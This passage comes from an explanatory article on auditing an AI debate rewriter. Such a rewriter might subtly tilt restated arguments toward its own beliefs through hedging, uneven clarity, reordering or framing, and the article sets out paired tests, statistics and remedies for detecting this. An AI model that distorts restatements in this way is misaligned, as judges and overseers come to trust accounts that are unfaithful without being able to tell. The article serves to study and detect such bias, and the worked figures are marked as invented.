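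People aren't good at noticing this kind of influence. After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked their judges whether the debate had seemed biased. 

Of those who read an altered debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who read an ordinary one. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly identified the altered side. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have helped them resist it, or people may tend to call a side biased once they have decided against it. The judges who identified the altered side were no more accurate than the others about the culprit.

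Those judges could compare an altered side with an ordinary one. A rewriter puts both sides into the same style, so a judge has even less to notice.

If the rewriter's opinion is useful, the operator can give it to the judge separately, as a probability next to the two cases. The debaters could then respond to it. The debater for Mercury could explain why so many people believe Venus is nearest, and why they are wrong. But the restatements would still have to be neutral, or the judge would count the same opinion twice.

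## Tests that would detect a tilt

AI developers already test whether their models treat opposing sides alike, mostly on political subjects. In these tests the model writes new text rather than restating someone else's argument, but an operator can borrow much of their design to audit a debate rewriter.

### Paired requests about politics

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Both requests in a pair asked for the same kind of text, such as a persuasive essay, but from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defended one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points would get a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's two models 94% and 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick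 66%.

Anthropic also measures how often a response acknowledges opposing views, and treats a higher rate as better. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the model did this in 75.8% of cases in the company's chat app, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8. That may be a good habit in an assistant, but a debate rewriter with the same habit would add the opponent's objections to a debater's case. The failures Anthropic describes in Opus 4.8 are more relevant to debate. The older model was more likely than Opus 5 to treat one side more fully, or to attach disclaimers to only one side.

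OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults, including uneven coverage and language that dismisses the user's view, such as scare quotes around the user's words. The worst average was 0.138, for o3. Even the answers that OpenAI had prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so a score means little without a baseline.

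*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses control pairs as a baseline. It compares models' scores on these with their scores on the main pairs, which are legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps, although their control scores were similar to other models'. Much of the gap came from the models engaging with one scenario and not the other. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the main pairs. An audit of a rewriter should count refusals separately too, because an operator would notice them without an audit.

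A good score on one of these tests doesn't rule out bias. Phan and colleagues used Anthropic's public pairs to test whether GPT-5.5 helps or refuses both sides alike, and it scored 90%. It scored only 38.0% on their own test for uneven framing. A model can help both sides equally and still frame them differently.

### An audit of the rewriter

What matters in a debate is the verdict, so an audit should compare verdicts with and without the rewriter:

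1. Ask the rewriter each question several times before it sees any argument. Repeat the question in other words and with the answers in the opposite order. If the rewriter always gives the same answer, record it as the prior. Otherwise, drop the question.
2. From the questions whose correct answers are known, select equal numbers that the rewriter gets right and wrong.
3. Write a mirrored pair of arguments for each question, with the same length, number of reasons and kind of evidence. Try them on some judges and adjust them until the side that fits the prior wins about half of the debates.
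4. Have the rewriter restate both sides, using the exact instructions it will have in real use.
5. Have one judge decide the original debate and a separate judge decide the rewritten one. Each judge names a winner and gives a probability.
6. Count the flips toward the rewriter's prior and the flips away from it.

The method for recording priors is close to the one Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used on debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They also calculated how much each model's answers varied between runs. An operator could use the same measure to check whether firmer priors produce more tilt.

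Each version of the debate needs its own judges, because nobody can read a debate afresh after deciding it. The operator should assign human judges to the two versions at random. An AI model can judge both versions if it sees each one in a new conversation.

The mix of questions matters because a rewriter can improve verdicts without any tilt. Suppose removing misleading rhetoric changes 62 verdicts, all from wrong to right. If the rewriter's prior is correct on 70% of the questions, about 43 of the flips will go toward the prior and 19 away from it. That split would look like strong evidence of a tilt, even though there is none. If the prior is correct on half of the questions, the flips should split about evenly.

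Unmatched arguments can cause a similar false alarm. Suppose the side that the rewriter disbelieves wins 280 of 400 original debates, and rewriting makes the judge less predictable, so that 15% of verdicts flip at random. Then 42 verdicts flip toward the rewriter's prior and 18 flip away from it, because the disbelieved side had more wins to lose. If each side had won 200 debates, 30 verdicts would flip in each direction.

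The operator should use new judges for the audit and not reuse the verdicts from the trial. Some pairs will have looked balanced in the trial only by chance, and their verdicts would shift on a second reading even if no one had rewritten the pairs.

### A worked example with 400 debates

Suppose an operator audits 400 debates and gets these invented results:

| | Rewritten: believed side wins | Rewritten: other side wins |
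|---|---|---|
| **Original: believed side wins** | 178 | 22 |
| **Original: other side wins** | 40 | 160 |

The side that the rewriter agrees with won 200 of the 400 original debates and 218 of the rewritten ones. The verdict flipped toward that side in 40 debates and away from it in 22, a net tilt of 18 debates, or 4.5 percentage points.

To check whether this could be chance, the operator can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 338 debates in which the verdict stayed the same. If the rewriter had no tilt, each of the 62 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

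χ² = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 324 / 62 ≈ 5.2

A rewriter with no tilt would produce a value this large about 2% of the time, or about 3% by an exact calculation for 62 coin tosses. The 95% interval for the tilt runs from 0.7 to 8.3 points. The operator would have fairly good evidence of a tilt but only a vague idea of its size.

If there were 31 flips each way, the rewriter would have changed just as many verdicts, but χ² would be zero, so the audit would show noise without tilt. It still couldn't rule out a tilt of 2 or 3 points, because the interval would run from −3.9 to 3.9 points.

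Some of the noise comes from the judges. To measure it, the operator can have a second set of judges decide the original debates. If they disagree with the first set in 48 debates, 25 in one direction and 23 in the other, then most of the 62 flips would probably have happened without a rewriter. The tilt would still be there, because such evenly split disagreement doesn't explain why the flips in the rewritten debates went mostly one way.

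### How many debates a small tilt needs

If a share d of verdicts flip and the net tilt is t, the number of debates needed for an 80% chance of a significant result (p below 0.05) is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · d / t²

In the worked example, d is 0.155. The table also shows what happens if the operator reduces the noise, for instance by having several judges vote on each version.

| Net tilt | Debates needed if 15.5% of verdicts flip | Debates needed if 8% flip |
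|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 600 | 310 |
| 2 points | 3,040 | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 12,200 | 6,280 |

Even if the true tilt is 4.5 points, 400 debates aren't quite enough, because they would produce a significant result only about 63% of the time.

Comparing the judges' probabilities takes fewer debates than counting flips, because a move from 60% to 55% counts as evidence even though the winner stays the same. Suppose the original margins have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and rewriting moves each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.8. About 15.5% of verdicts would flip, as in the example. A net tilt of 2 points would mean an average shift of about 0.085 in log-odds toward the prior, which about 700 debates would be enough to detect. This only works if the judges give meaningful probabilities, unlike an AI judge that answers "80%" to almost everything.

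Shorter debates would also save money. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that removing the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles did not measurably change how well the judges did. An operator could start with opening statements alone, but would miss any distortion that builds up as debaters reply to rewritten turns.

These calculations assume that every debate is about a different question. The rewriter will probably treat four debates about the planets in the same way, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Kochelka and colleagues had this problem with sentences from the same record, and kept them together when calculating their intervals. An auditor can likewise keep debates about the same question together.

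### Tests for smoothing, uneven clarity and imposed framing

Verdicts can reveal a tilt, but not which edits caused it. Smaller tests can help identify those edits, and some are easy enough to run whenever the operator changes the instructions.

To test for smoothing, the operator can plant counterintuitive claims in arguments and check whether the rewriter weakens them. Each argument has two versions, identical except that one makes a claim the rewriter accepts and the other makes an equally blunt claim it rejects. A simple program can then count added words like "may", "some" and "claims". It won't catch every hedge, but it avoids the bias that a judging model could add. If a rewriter hedged 6.0% of the claims it rejected and 0.4% of those it accepted, as GPT-4o did in its summaries, roughly 150 claims of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

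A useful test includes some claims that sound surprising but that the rewriter correctly classifies as true. If the rewriter hedges these too, the cause is probably how the claims sound, not a failure to classify them as true. The hedging would put the debater for Mercury at a disadvantage in either case, but the operator would know that a better-informed rewriter might not help.

Uneven clarity requires human readers and questions about the reasoning. The operator should write the questions from the originals, before seeing the rewrites, and aim them at the steps on which each case depends. For Mercury, one could be "Why does this debater think that Venus's closest approach doesn't settle the matter?" Each reader sees only one version of one case. The results might look like this:

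| | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the rewriter believes | 72% | 80% | +8 |
| Cases the rewriter disbelieves | 70% | 66% | −4 |

The rewriter has created a 12-point gap. Detecting a gap of this size would take about 460 independent answers in each of the four groups. A fifth group should answer the questions without reading anything, because questions about the familiar side may be easy to guess.

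Kochelka and colleagues found a hint of uneven clarity in a much simpler task. False data lowered the fluency of the models' sentences by 0.071 points on a five-point scale and their faithfulness by 0.049. Both effects are tiny, and the judging model's scores matched people's less closely for fluency than for faithfulness.

For imposed framing, the operator can show both rewritten cases to people who know nothing about the rewriter's prior and ask which side the editor favoured. If 120 of 200 readers of the debate about the planets chose Venus, guessing alone would be unlikely to produce that result (p ≈ 0.005). But people might choose Venus because they assume an editor believes what everyone else does. A second group should therefore answer the same question about the original pair, and only the difference between the groups would count as evidence of imposed framing.

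A negative result wouldn't prove much, since only 30% of the people who judged Liu and colleagues' altered debates could identify the altered side. Asking readers what each debater has to prove might be a more sensitive test. Readers of the original debate about the planets should say that both debaters have to show which planet is nearest on average. If readers of the rewritten version say that the debater for Mercury has to justify using an average, the rewriter has changed the criteria.

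Reviewers could also use a checklist. Phan and colleagues have one that lists 38 techniques and, for each, which side benefits when a writer uses it unevenly. For example, leaving out context favours the interpretation that the context would have undermined. Reviewers could record each technique they find and add up the results for each side.

### Why checking each sentence isn't enough

A tilted text can pass a check that every rewritten sentence means the same as the original, though that check would be much easier to run. A change of order, like the one in the argument about the tunnel, doesn't alter any facts, so the check would miss it.

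Small changes can also add up. Suppose each side's case has twelve sentences, and the rewriter changes each one just enough to move the judge by 0.015 in log-odds, or from 50% to 50.4%. No reasonable checker would reject a sentence for that. But if all 24 changes favour the same side and their effects add together, the total is 0.36, which takes an undecided judge to 59%. That is about as much as the manipulative techniques in the detective debates achieved. If the changes went in random directions, the total would typically be only about 0.07, or from 50% to 52%, but a checker who looks at sentences one at a time couldn't tell the two rewriters apart.

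A stricter checker would not solve the problem either. Anthropic points out that if qualifying words such as "although" had to appear in the same position in both responses, models would rarely pass, because wording varies even between balanced texts. A checker strict enough to reject a change of 0.015 would also reject nearly every fair rewrite.

### Finding the cause

Even a well-designed audit only shows that verdicts move in the same direction as the rewriter's prior. The rewriter might instead favour answers that are easier to explain or that sound more positive, and those may also be the answers that match its prior. Posing some questions in reverse would help to separate the effect of the prior from a preference for positive answers. Removing instructions one at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok, would show whether one of them is responsible.

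The most direct way to test the prior is to change it. The operator could tell the model before half of the rewrites that the evidence favours Venus, and before the other half that it favours Mercury, keeping everything else the same. If the flips follow the stated view, the view must be causing them. Tsirtsis and colleagues used political prefaces in this way to check that their stance scores were detecting real biases, and the edits shifted as expected.

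A weakness of this test is that a model may take a stated view as a hint about what the operator wants. It might then favour Venus when told to believe in Venus, but faithfully restate arguments against beliefs it learned in training. The test therefore shows that a rewriter's view can cause a tilt, but not how much of the 4.5 points in the worked example comes from the rewriter's own prior.

Using rewriters that disagree avoids the problem. Suppose one model answers Venus, another answers Mercury, and both rewrite the same debates. If each model's rewrites produce more flips toward its own answer, the cause can't be that one answer is easier to explain or sounds more positive, because that would affect both models in the same way. The models will also differ in style and ability, so each should give the conventional answer on half of the questions to keep those differences from distorting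 the result.

It is difficult to find enough questions on which models disagree. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies expressed largely similar opinions and had similar biases, perhaps because they learned from much of the same internet text. Where the models do disagree, their priors may also be weak, and a weak prior may not cause much tilt.

An operator shouldn't be reassured when several models approve a rewrite, because they may all miss the same tilt. Suppose each of three models would miss a given tilt 40% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it 6.4% of the time. But if all three miss it because they share a bias towards the view that Venus is the planet nearest Earth, they will miss it together, and three approvals will be no better evidence than one.

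Agreement between graders can also look more impressive than it is. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar comparison agreed 85% of the time. But most pairs passed, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* gives an example of the graders' disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A debate rewriter could fail similarly by turning one side's argument into a pleasant description of the issue.

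### What remedies would have to achieve

The easiest way to eliminate tilt is to stop rewriting, so a remedy has to pass a second test. The operator can add debates in which one side uses jargon or padding and measure how much of the resulting advantage the rewriter removes. A good remedy reduces the tilt and still removes most of that advantage.

Lighter edits are the obvious thing to try, since correcting grammar moved the students' essays much less than rewriting them did. In the audit, they should reduce flips in both directions. Suppose the flips fall from 62 to 20, with 14 toward the prior and 6 away from it. The net tilt is now 2 points and χ² is 3.2 (p ≈ 0.07), which isn't significant. This doesn't show that the tilt has gone, because 70% of the flips now go toward the prior, compared with 65% before. The rewriter interferes less but is no more balanced. Lighter edits also keep more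 of the debaters' wording, so whether they are good enough depends on how much of the rhetoric they leave in.

Stricter instructions take even less work, but their results are hard to predict. In the summarisation experiments, they made some models considerably more faithful. But when Kochelka and colleagues told their models to treat every record as authoritative and not to correct or hedge it, the average faithfulness score changed by only −0.012, and nearly half of the outputs were identical. There was little unfaithfulness to fix. Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness with Claude models, and found that the framing became more balanced but the responses became less helpful by about as much. A rewriter that responded like this might hedge both sides. The operator could detect that by including some lopsided debates in the audit. If judges are 85% sure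 of the winner when they read the originals and 70% sure when they read the rewrites, the rewriter is narrowing the gap between the two sides.

Another option is to choose at random, for each debate, between two rewriters with opposed priors. If one produces 40 flips toward conventional answers like the Venus one and 22 away, and the other does the reverse, the average is 31 each way. The verdicts are as noisy as before, but in training, where a small consistent push does the most harm, the debaters no longer learn that conventional answers earn more reward. This only works fully if the two tilts are equal. If the second rewriter's tilt were half as strong, a tilt of 1.1 points would remain. It may also be hard to find a capable model with the opposite prior, and a model that has only been told to disagree may tilt too much or too little.

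The operator could instead give each debater a rewriter that favours their side. Neither case would then be rewritten by a model that favours the other side, but one debater might get the better writer. To check for this, the operator could swap the rewriters and see whether the winner changes.

Finally, the judge could keep the originals and read them whenever the rewrites seem unclear or a debater complains of being misrepresented. In the audit, a third group of judges would get both versions. If the originals help, this group should flip toward the prior less often than the judges who saw only the rewrites. The operator should also record how often the judges open the originals and whether the jargon and padding influence them again when they do.

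The main risk is that judges won't check the restatement against the original. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges only when the judges treated a critic's statements as claims to check. In two of their five pairings of debaters and judges, the judges checked far less once a critic had joined the debate, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A judge who trusts a fluent restatement in the same way has no reason to open the original, particularly if the restatement agrees with what the judge already believes.
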